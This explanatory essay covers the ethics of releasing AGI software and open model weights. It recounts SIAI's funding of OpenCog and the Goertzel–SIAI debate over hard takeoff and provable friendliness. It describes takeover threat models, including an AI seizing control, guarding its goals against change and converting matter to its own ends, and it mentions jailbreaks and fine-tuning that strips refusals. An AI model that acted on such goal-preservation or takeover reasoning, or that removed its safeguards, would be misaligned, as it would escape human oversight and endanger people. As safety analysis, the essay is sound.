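# Ethical responsibility in open-source AGI development and the role of safety institutes

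## What does it mean to release AGI software openly?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, which most developers take to mean at or above the human level. Some of the companies and volunteer projects that aim at AGI publish part or all of their work online, where anyone can copy, run and change it. Others keep the work on their own machines and sell access to it. Publication gives a powerful tool to people who could never have built it, and the developer loses control of it. This raises ethical questions about what developers owe to the people a published system may help or harm, how they should decide what to publish, and what organisations devoted to AI safety can contribute.

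### What counts as AGI

Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires it to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides general intelligence into ten domains taken from the psychology of human ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI models on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory as a critical weakness. Earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007) measured intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and Chollet (2019) by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists these definitions and objects to using humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not very general either.

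Whether present systems count as AGI depends on the definition. In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found the field's veterans divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term, had been using Astra and thought it still lacked a creative spark.

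The ethics of release depends little on which definition of AGI is right. A model can be useful or dangerous without meeting any definition, and developers working toward AGI have to decide what to publish long before anyone agrees that they have built it.

### From source code to weights

What these developers publish has changed. In 2008 OpenCog, an early open-source AGI project, offered source code for a cognitive architecture, a design in which programmers specify the components of a mind and how they work together. Today a system's abilities come mostly from its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. Nobody can read these numbers the way a programmer reads code, but anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

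The agent software around a model's weights, which developers call a harness, gives the model its tools and passes results back and forth. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone can write a new harness for published weights. A developer that tests a model before release therefore learns only what it can do with the harnesses available then, and someone else may later build one that improves its performance.

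### The parts of a release

"Releasing a model" can mean sharing many different things. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification*, from the Linux Foundation's AI arm, LF AI & Data (2024), lists 17 components. The table groups the main ones and adds agent software.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture code | The learned numbers and the structure they fit into | Run the model, fine-tune it, build products on it, pass it on |
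| Training code and recipe | The programs and settings that produced the weights | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat the training given data and computers |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Trace errors and biases to their source; with the training code, build a similar model |
| Evaluation results, code and data | Test scores and the tests behind them | Check the developer's claims |
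| Agent software | Tools and the code that connects them to the model | Have the model carry out tasks instead of only answering |
| Licence | Legal terms for each part | Know which uses the developer permits |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It costs little, while training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also add harmful skills or weaken a model's refusals, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training without noticing.

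### Open source and open weights

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls data information, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but it must describe where that data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it.

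LF AI & Data's specification has three grades of openness. The lowest, Class III or "Open Model", covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets and snapshots of the weights from intermediate stages of training. Every class also requires open licences for nearly all of its parts, because files released under restrictive terms are not open. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the paper behind the specification, classes BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, as only "source-available". BigScience published the weights, data and code, but BLOOM's licence restricts what people may do with it.

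Few releases meet the OSI's standard. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, named the research models OLMo and Pythia as examples of open-source AI, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as models that do not comply. Compliance was still rare in September 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the OSI requires. Nearly all of these models are more accurately called open-weight, because anyone can download the weights but the other components may or may not be public.

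Some of these releases also carry licence conditions. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model while releasing a small version on standard open-source terms. Such conditions may have little effect. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

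The distinction matters because openness is supposed to let people use and alter a model, which requires the weights, and also check how the developer made it, which requires the data and training code. A typical 2026 release includes the weights but withholds much of the data and code.

### What a developer can still do after launch

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and others are in software around the model. For example, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 launched with a system that passed questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model.

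Every request to a closed model goes to the developer's computers, so the developer decides who can use it. Anthropic, for example, opened Fable 5 to the public but kept the related Mythos 5 for selected partners. If a customer tries to write malicious software with a closed model, the developer can monitor the requests, spot a pattern of abuse and ban the account. If the customer has found a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, the developer can patch the filters or retrain the model. All customers get the repaired version at once because none of them has a copy of the old one. If patching is not enough, the developer can withdraw the model.

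On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers in order to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disputed the government's reasoning. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Whether or not the order was justified, it could take effect because the weights had never left the company.

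A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it described as approaching Fable's performance. An order of the same kind would do little once such weights are public. The developer does not receive requests from people running their own copies, so it cannot monitor their use or ban their accounts. These users can leave out any filter that is separate from the model. Refusals can be trained into the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the flawed copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can no longer trace misuse to its source or ensure that AI-generated text and images carry a label.

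Withdrawing an openly released model can only slow its use. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete the files. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

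Some control remains in practice, especially over the largest models. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, and its report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban its customers. But that power belongs to the hosts, who differ in how they use it, and an organisation with its own data centre does not need a host.

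A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once others have copies. A company that later decides against open release can therefore apply that decision only to new models. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but people still have copies of Llama.

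A developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but one that wrongly releases a model openly cannot correct the error. Evidence about a model's dangers is therefore far more useful before an open release than after it, whereas the developer of a closed model can still monitor it after launch and fix problems. This does not mean that waiting is always right, because the benefits people miss in the meantime may be large. A closed model also may not stay closed, since thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

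### Developers and safety institutes at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, and Meta has joined them, as City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where the main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection release open models in the United States, as does the French company Mistral in Europe. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* covered new open models from Nvidia and Reflection in October. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

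Safety institutes are organisations whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI. Some are government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and does research on protecting open-weight models. Others are independent evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human would need. The rest are research organisations, mostly non-profits, that study how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. One of these is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped to pay for OpenCog under the name it used until 2013, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). The groups are not sharply separated. For example, Concordia AI, a social enterprise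 concerned with AI safety, wrote its framework for open-weight releases with Z.ai, a developer of such models.

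## What happened when a safety institute funded an open-source AGI project?

SIAI, now called MIRI, existed to make sure advanced AI would turn out well for humanity, and many of its people thought most ways of building AGI would end in disaster. In January 2008 it nevertheless began paying two programmers to work on OpenCog, a software framework whose founders hoped to develop it into an AGI. By October 2010 the institute had dropped the project.

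### Two sponsors with the same people in charge

OpenCog grew out of software owned by Novamente LLC, a company headed by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalled that SIAI and Novamente seed-funded the project together, and that SIAI's support was instrumental in launching it. *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's wiki, credits SIAI mainly with money and Novamente mainly with staff and other resources. SIAI funded a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Google then paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related project, OpenBiomind, in the summer of 2008, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008).

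The two sponsors were less separate than this division suggests. The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008), the newsletter that announced OpenCog, lists Goertzel as both SIAI's Director of Research and chief executive of Novamente. His co-manager, David Hart, was SIAI's Director of Open Source Projects and also ran his own company. The announcement names Goertzel, Hart, Gama and Pitt, who were all there to build the software, and mentions nobody assigned to check the project on the institute's behalf.

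Goertzel was SIAI's research director, but he later wrote that OpenCog was the only SIAI research he ever directed and that other people ran the rest. The two sides occasionally discussed working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it. SIAI had one open project and a separate research group with different ideas. An outsider could reasonably have mistaken open development for the institute's strategy, because its research director led an open-source AGI project.

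### What OpenCog published

The framework was meant to let researchers combine AI programs that they would otherwise have written separately. Its core was the AtomSpace, a store of knowledge in the computer's working memory that every program could read and change. The CogServer ran and scheduled the programs. These included MOSES, which searches for small programs that perform a task, and PLN, which reasons with uncertain information by combining logic with probability. Other modules prepared English text for analysis or connected the system to a virtual world. The developers also published OpenCogPrime, a design for how these parts might together form an AGI.

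The developers released the code in pieces. SIAI set no date for a first version in February 2008, and in March the developers were aiming for the second half of the year. In January 2009, *OpenCog pre-1.0* (ferrouswheel, 2009) announced a pre-1.0 version of the software in a public directory of machine-learning code.

The code carried the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and share the software but requires people who offer a modified version as an online service to give its users the source code. The licence does not restrict what people use the software for, so neither SIAI nor Novamente could have invoked it against someone building something dangerous.

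### The safety tools that did not appear

OpenCog's long-term goal was to accelerate the development of beneficial AGI. According to the wiki page, this goal included "tools and protocols for AGI safety". In the "OpenCog Safety" section of its newsletter, SIAI acknowledged that the open-source approach carried obvious risks as the system became more intelligent. The institute promised serious analysis and said its staff and colleagues were already heavily involved in it.

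The results of that work are hard to find in the software. Around the beginning of 2009, the wiki page listed the framework, the reasoning and learning programs, the interfaces and the AGI design, but no component whose purpose was safety. The people around OpenCog did produce papers. The workshop at AGI-08, a conference on AGI held in Memphis in March 2008, included one by Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj on stages of ethical development in AGI systems, as well as Hart and Goertzel's description of OpenCog. Pitt, whose work on the code SIAI had funded, later wrote a paper with Goertzel that compared open with closed development and made nine proposals for keeping open AGI friendly.

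SIAI argued that it didn't need to hurry because early versions of OpenCog would fall extremely short of AGI, so even a very successful project would face the deeper ethical questions in practice only later. It was right about the software. As late as January 2012, Goertzel thought the developers had implemented perhaps half of the design. But the schedule depended on SIAI still being involved when those questions became practical, and SIAI left long before then.

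### Hibbard's question about SIAI's politics

Some outsiders found SIAI's position odd from the start. At the same workshop, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented *Open Source AI*, a paper in favour of publishing AI designs. In it, he called the institute's political position "puzzling". He wrote that SIAI's long-time leader had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics, yet also held that AI had to follow strict design constraints if humanity was to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce such constraints if governments did not. One possibility was that SIAI meant to build a friendly AI itself and have it take control of the world before governments could react or better-funded competitors could catch up. In that case, he could not see why the institute put so much effort into publicising the subject through its annual Singularity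 Summit conferences.

Hibbard, an advocate of open development, saw OpenCog as a hopeful sign. He noted that Goertzel had become Director of Research in early 2007, that under him SIAI was sponsoring an open-source project, and that the institute's leadership was becoming "more diffuse". Still, he had identified a real tension. An institute that expects to find a safe design before anyone else builds AGI has reason to slow its competitors down, or at least not to help them, but OpenCog gave competitors the same tools as everyone else. SIAI could pursue both approaches in 2008 because neither had come close to producing an AGI.

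### How the partnership lapsed

Goertzel wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" when Tyler Emerson handed SIAI over to Michael Vassar. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Emerson as executive director from 2004 to 2009. SIAI then decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up a title that no longer involved any work. He still used it at the Singularity Summit in October 2009, in a talk on virtual pets and robot children as routes to beneficial AGI. A year later he described himself as an adviser to SIAI and said that this was going well.

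This is one participant's account, although the dates fit. SIAI's finances do not suggest an obvious alternative explanation. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, found that SIAI took in more than it spent every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it appears to have spent a surplus from the year before. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, a large sum for a small organisation, which may have made its leaders more selective about funding. Nothing in the study connects the theft to OpenCog.

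Goertzel does not say that SIAI left because its people thought his work was dangerous. They argued about the danger in public only after the partnership had lapsed, though the disagreement was much older. He later recalled having essentially the same argument with Vassar and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, years before 2010, and with Emerson before that. Evidently the disagreement had not kept SIAI from working with him.

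By February 2011 the institute was doing quite different work. That month Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI. According to Karnofsky's notes, which do not mention OpenCog, they described theoretical work on how an AI could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same goal, efforts to publish in academic journals, a fellowship programme, and two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing. They put total spending at about $500,000 a year.

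Karnofsky suggested that a group with real insights into AGI should be able to prove it by publishing or selling innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The SIAI representatives were doubtful. Their mission was to make sure friendly AI came before unfriendly AI, and releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous and work directly against our mission". They said SIAI was still discussing the question internally and might change its view. Karnofsky thought the benefits of publishing probably outweighed the risks.

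OpenCog was the kind of general-purpose AGI knowledge that worried the representatives in 2011, yet three years earlier SIAI had paid people to write it and give it away. The later position would have been a good reason to stop funding it, but it is unclear whether it was SIAI's reason, because the representatives were discussing patents and commercial products, not SIAI's decision a year or two before.

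### The "Scary Idea"

The public argument began in October 2010, when Goertzel wrote on his blog about his plans for OpenCog and readers who shared SIAI's outlook posted many objections in the comments. Some told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone, and that they hoped his work would fail. He replied with an essay on what he called SIAI's Scary Idea, which he defined as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. SIAI called an AGI with such a guarantee "Friendly".

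Goertzel did not think that AGI was safe. He agreed that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. What he disputed was that this was the likely result of work like his, and that a proof therefore had to come first. He said that he had looked for a written argument for these claims without finding one, so he put one together from conversations and online writings. It had four premises, in his own words and not those of any SIAI researcher:

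- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values are only roughly human may soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The system improves itself repeatedly, its intelligence increases enormously, and people have little hope of stopping it.
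- Unless it begins with a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. Readers discussed this point on LessWrong, a forum that SIAI had founded, in a thread with the same title as his essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One argued that an intelligent AGI would cooperate with humans because it had more to gain from a long partnership than from a quick conquest. Others replied that this holds only if humans are the best trading partners available, and that an AGI would gain more by turning the same matter into something more productive if it could. The forum members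 did not speak for the institute, but their reply explains why many people on the forum thought that an AGI could be deadly without being hostile.

Goertzel's better objection was that the claim is beside the point, because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a goal system that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. This is a good answer to an argument about random minds, but it does not address the fragility of values, which is the worry that designers could aim a mind at human values and narrowly miss. To that, he replied that human values have changed a great deal over time, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. But all of that change happened among humans, who have similar brains and needs, so it is weak evidence about a machine that has neither.

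He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong view on what would follow a takeoff if the AGI's design seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

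### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof that SIAI wanted. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise their theories. The proof would also need a precise statement of the goal, but "safety" and "friendliness" are vague, and people understand human values largely through experience and empathy. He also suspected that any system able to reach high intelligence on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some extent. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, was an AI that might keep its original goals while repeatedly rewriting itself. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

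Hibbard had raised a related problem in 2008. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard answered that intentions have to be implemented in physical machinery, so a proof about the intentions requires a proof about the machinery.

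Goertzel proposed instead that researchers build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants, video-game characters and household robots, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. They would use the results to try to develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then have much better information for deciding whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause development, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous uses of technology. He thought that waiting also did harm, since people were dying of diseases that an AGI could help cure.

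Under SIAI's premises, the plan was reckless because one of the early systems might take off. If Goertzel was right that takeoff comes only after obvious human-level ability, researchers would have time to learn from weaker systems and stop. Much of the dispute was therefore about how much warning there would be, which neither side could settle in 2010.

Another difficulty with the plan had more to do with openness. Goertzel wrote that he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early-stage AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff, yet OpenCog intended to publish those early systems. He called the risk real and said developers must think hard about it and protect against it as necessary, but he proposed no specific protection in the essay. After publishing an artificial toddler, OpenCog could not have stopped other people from experimenting with it.

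### SIAI's replies

The institute's fullest reply came in 2012 from Luke Muehlhauser, who had become its executive director after the partnership ended. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with considerable agreement between the two men. Both thought that AGI was likely in this century, that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

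Goertzel complained that SIAI supporters kept presenting the Scary Idea as a confident conclusion and then retreating when he challenged it. His example was a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010, with Anna Salamon of SIAI as a guest lecturer. As he remembered it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. When he objected that nobody would build a random mind, she said that some risk remained and the stakes were too high not to be careful.

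Salamon's last point deserves more credit than Goertzel gave it, since even a modest chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution. But it supports a weaker claim than the one she started with. A developer might respond to a small risk with extra testing or a slower release, but should stop if extinction is nearly certain. Goertzel said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity.

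Goertzel asked SIAI to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser sympathised, and said on the record that the idea was commonly held at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. But he did not accept Goertzel's suspicion that the argument was missing because it had holes, and said that he and his colleagues badly wanted to write such papers but were short of time.

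In the meantime, he could offer a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012). *Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI could well follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value if nobody controls it. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this. He complained that the chapter defended what most people interested in the subject already believed and left out the claim that had made SIAI's supporters tell him to stop.

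Muehlhauser's case was stronger when they discussed goals. Goertzel had said that a superintelligence that wanted to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse would be pursuing a "stupid" goal, and he suspected that a truly intelligent system would drift away from it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with this goal would have no reason to change it, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He drew on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals, whatever those goals are. Goertzel thought this argument worked only for separate AIs competing for resources. He also doubted that a real intelligence could be driven entirely by explicit goals, but conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this.

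The exchange left SIAI with a serious reason to think that intelligence alone would not make an AGI kind. It did not establish that an AGI built and raised as Goertzel proposed would almost certainly kill everyone. Nobody had shown that his approach was safe either, and neither side had published strong reasons for its confidence.

### After SIAI left

OpenCog continued without the institute. In another post that October, *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he and his colleagues had a 900-page account of their design and a great deal left to build. Novamente was still paying for a small amount of work. Later funders included the Hong Kong government and the robot maker Hanson Robotics, and the project became affiliated with SingularityNET, a company Goertzel helped found. OpenCog's developers eventually began rewriting the system under the name OpenCog Hyperon.

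The project, OpenCog, was still active in 2020. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, lists it among 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. The institute's first survey, in 2017, found 45, but most of the increase came from better search methods. Using those methods, the researchers found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, and 57 of those were still active in 2020.

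About half of the 72 projects published their code. The researchers saw this as a policy problem because it makes AGI development accessible to anyone anywhere. Most of the projects were not active on safety, and some openly dismissed the subject. A project counted as active if it was trying to make its AGI safe or merely stated that it supported other people's safety work. The survey relied on public information, mostly in English, so it may have missed work that developers never wrote about. Even so, it suggests that OpenCog was unusual in 2008 for having a safety institute as a founder and safety among its stated aims.

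Those aims did not come with a named tool, a deadline or a person responsible. The most useful lesson of the case is probably that, without such specifics, a developer and a funder can agree in good faith that safety matters, put it in the project's description, and spend the money on everything else. One project cannot prove that firmer commitments would have worked better. OpenCog's harmless record also does not support Goertzel's predictions or undermine SIAI's, because the software never became capable enough to test them.

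The case does show how little influence a funder keeps over an open project. SIAI could stop paying programmers, and Goertzel could give back his title, but the code was already public and other sponsors were free to support it. If OpenCog had started to approach human-level intelligence in 2011, SIAI would have had hardly more control over what happened next than any outsider.

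## Does openness make powerful AI safer or more dangerous?

Goertzel and SIAI disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be, but people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to publish. Someone who expects AGI to be deadly might want to keep it from careless people, or might want as many people as possible to check it for mistakes. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers were as divided on this as everyone else.

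### Finding and fixing flaws

Hibbard argued that developers should publish their AI designs. He thought nobody could guarantee that a design would stay friendly, so the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible examine it for flaws. He favored publishing even if a proof of friendliness were possible, because mathematical proofs often contain errors that other people find after publication, and somebody also has to check that the software meets the proof's assumptions.

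Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, appealed to Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their experience, closed projects rarely get the same level of criticism as public ones. Hibbard also drew on his own experience of releasing Vis5D, a 3-D visualisation system, as open source in 1989. None of the problems he feared ever appeared. He admitted that this was anecdotal, and few people would want to misuse a visualisation program.

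These arguments are about source code and only partly carry over to weights. A programmer who finds a bug in code can trace it to particular lines, rewrite them and send the correction to the project. Someone who downloads a model's weights can test it as often as they like without the developer's permission, look at its internal numbers while it runs, and fine-tune it to see what changes. This lets many people test the model, which is valuable, but they can't read through the weights for faulty lines, as Hibbard wanted many people to do with code. Testers usually learn that the model fails in some situation without learning why, and fixing it means more training, which may disturb other behavior. The training data and code would help to find the cause, but most releases in 2026 leave these out.

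In July 2026, a group of technology companies relied on the same comparison in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Nvidia published. They wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. But software becomes more secure only when people install the fixes. The first argument against openness is therefore that people will discover flaws in any powerful model after its release, and the developer cannot fix them in every copy.

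Open-source software has this problem too, but its users usually want the fix. A hospital will update a faulty web server because the fault exposes the hospital to attack. If a model's flaw is that it helps people write malicious software, someone using it for that purpose has no reason to replace the model.

The signatories replied that closed models are not inherently safe either, because thieves can breach them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one is also a single point of failure. This is a good answer for flaws that hurt the user, such as wrong medical advice, since most users would welcome a better version, but it does not help much with deliberate misuse.

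### Access for safety researchers

Another argument for openness is that safety researchers need access to models' weights to study how the models work and test ways of controlling them. Most of these researchers do not work for the leading developers, so they can do more if developers publish the weights. But outsiders can also use the weights to make models more capable, so openness could speed up both kinds of work without favouring safety.

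In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested two reasons why openness might help safety work more than capability work. First, tests quickly show whether a system can do a task, so a team can fool itself more easily about safety than about capability, which makes an outside view more useful for safety. Second, safety is a public good, and people with no stake in a product may be more willing to work on it. Bostrom added that an unusually conscientious team might do worse by involving outsiders, but warned that most teams probably think they are unusually conscientious.

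Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement that open weights are at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. A more basic objection is that researchers can study a model without its weights being published. A developer can let selected outsiders work with the weights, and Bostrom favoured partial openness of this kind. However, the developer then decides who gets to scrutinise its model.

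### Power in a few hands

Hibbard also warned that a small group could use AI to take dictatorial control over everyone else. He argued that people who make decisions for others are tempted to serve themselves, and that the temptation grows with the stakes. Secrecy makes corruption harder to see, he said, so the public should insist on open designs. Goertzel and Pitt were suspicious of self-appointed elites even if their members were "genuine saints". They also doubted that a closed group could keep its secret. Someone might subvert its leaders, an outside party might use force, or a member might defect for money or after a quarrel.

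The best-known reply is Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), which questioned whether a monopoly would be so terrible. Alexander argued that governments can regulate a company or break it up, unless its AI becomes strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone reacts. That would take a hard takeoff, in which case openness would put the same power within reach of the most careless person. He thought even rule by a large corporation would be far better than human extinction.

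Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators. Alexander's post describes a careful developer, Dr. Good, who needs time to test his AI before the reckless Dr. Amoral copies it. Hibbard also objected to this example, asking how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good.

Publication may not spread power as widely as Hibbard hoped. Bostrom pointed out that if everyone has the same algorithms, the people with the most computers gain an advantage. If the obstacle is instead a missing idea, openness helps small groups. He illustrated this with a model that he admitted was too simple to be realistic. Suppose building an AI takes *k* separate ideas, and a researcher finds any given one at an average rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with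 probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* people finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

This advantage grows quickly with the number of ideas. If *p* is 10% and the team has ten members, *q* is about 65%. With five ideas to find, the lone researcher has one chance in 100,000 of finding all five, and the team has about a 12% chance. If other people have already published four of them, the lone researcher's chance rises to 10% and the team's to 65%. Openness here makes it much more likely that someone working alone, and answerable to nobody, finds the last idea.

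So far, computing power has been the greater obstacle to building a leading model, because training one is so expensive. Published weights let many more people use such a model, but owners of large data centres can still do much more with it.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Hibbard accepted that humanity has arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. He gave three reasons why AI is different:

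- Weapons technologies are useful only for killing and harming people.
- The elites who hold weapons secrets have reason not to use them, because a war would destroy productive capacity and cost them their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful.
- AI can help its owners to prevent other people from developing AI. This is much less true of weapons.

The second and third points are good reasons to fear a secret monopoly. Alexander observed that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly didn't press its advantage. This isn't very reassuring given Hibbard's second point, since an AI would be far more useful than a bomb for running an economy or watching a population.

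However, we can't infer from either point what strangers would do with a published AI. If a general-purpose model can guide someone through making a weapon, publishing the model also publishes that guidance. In one respect, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, whereas model weights need only computers. Alexander made this point with a parable in which well-meaning elites, afraid that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent a highly unstable one made from car parts and send instructions to every household.

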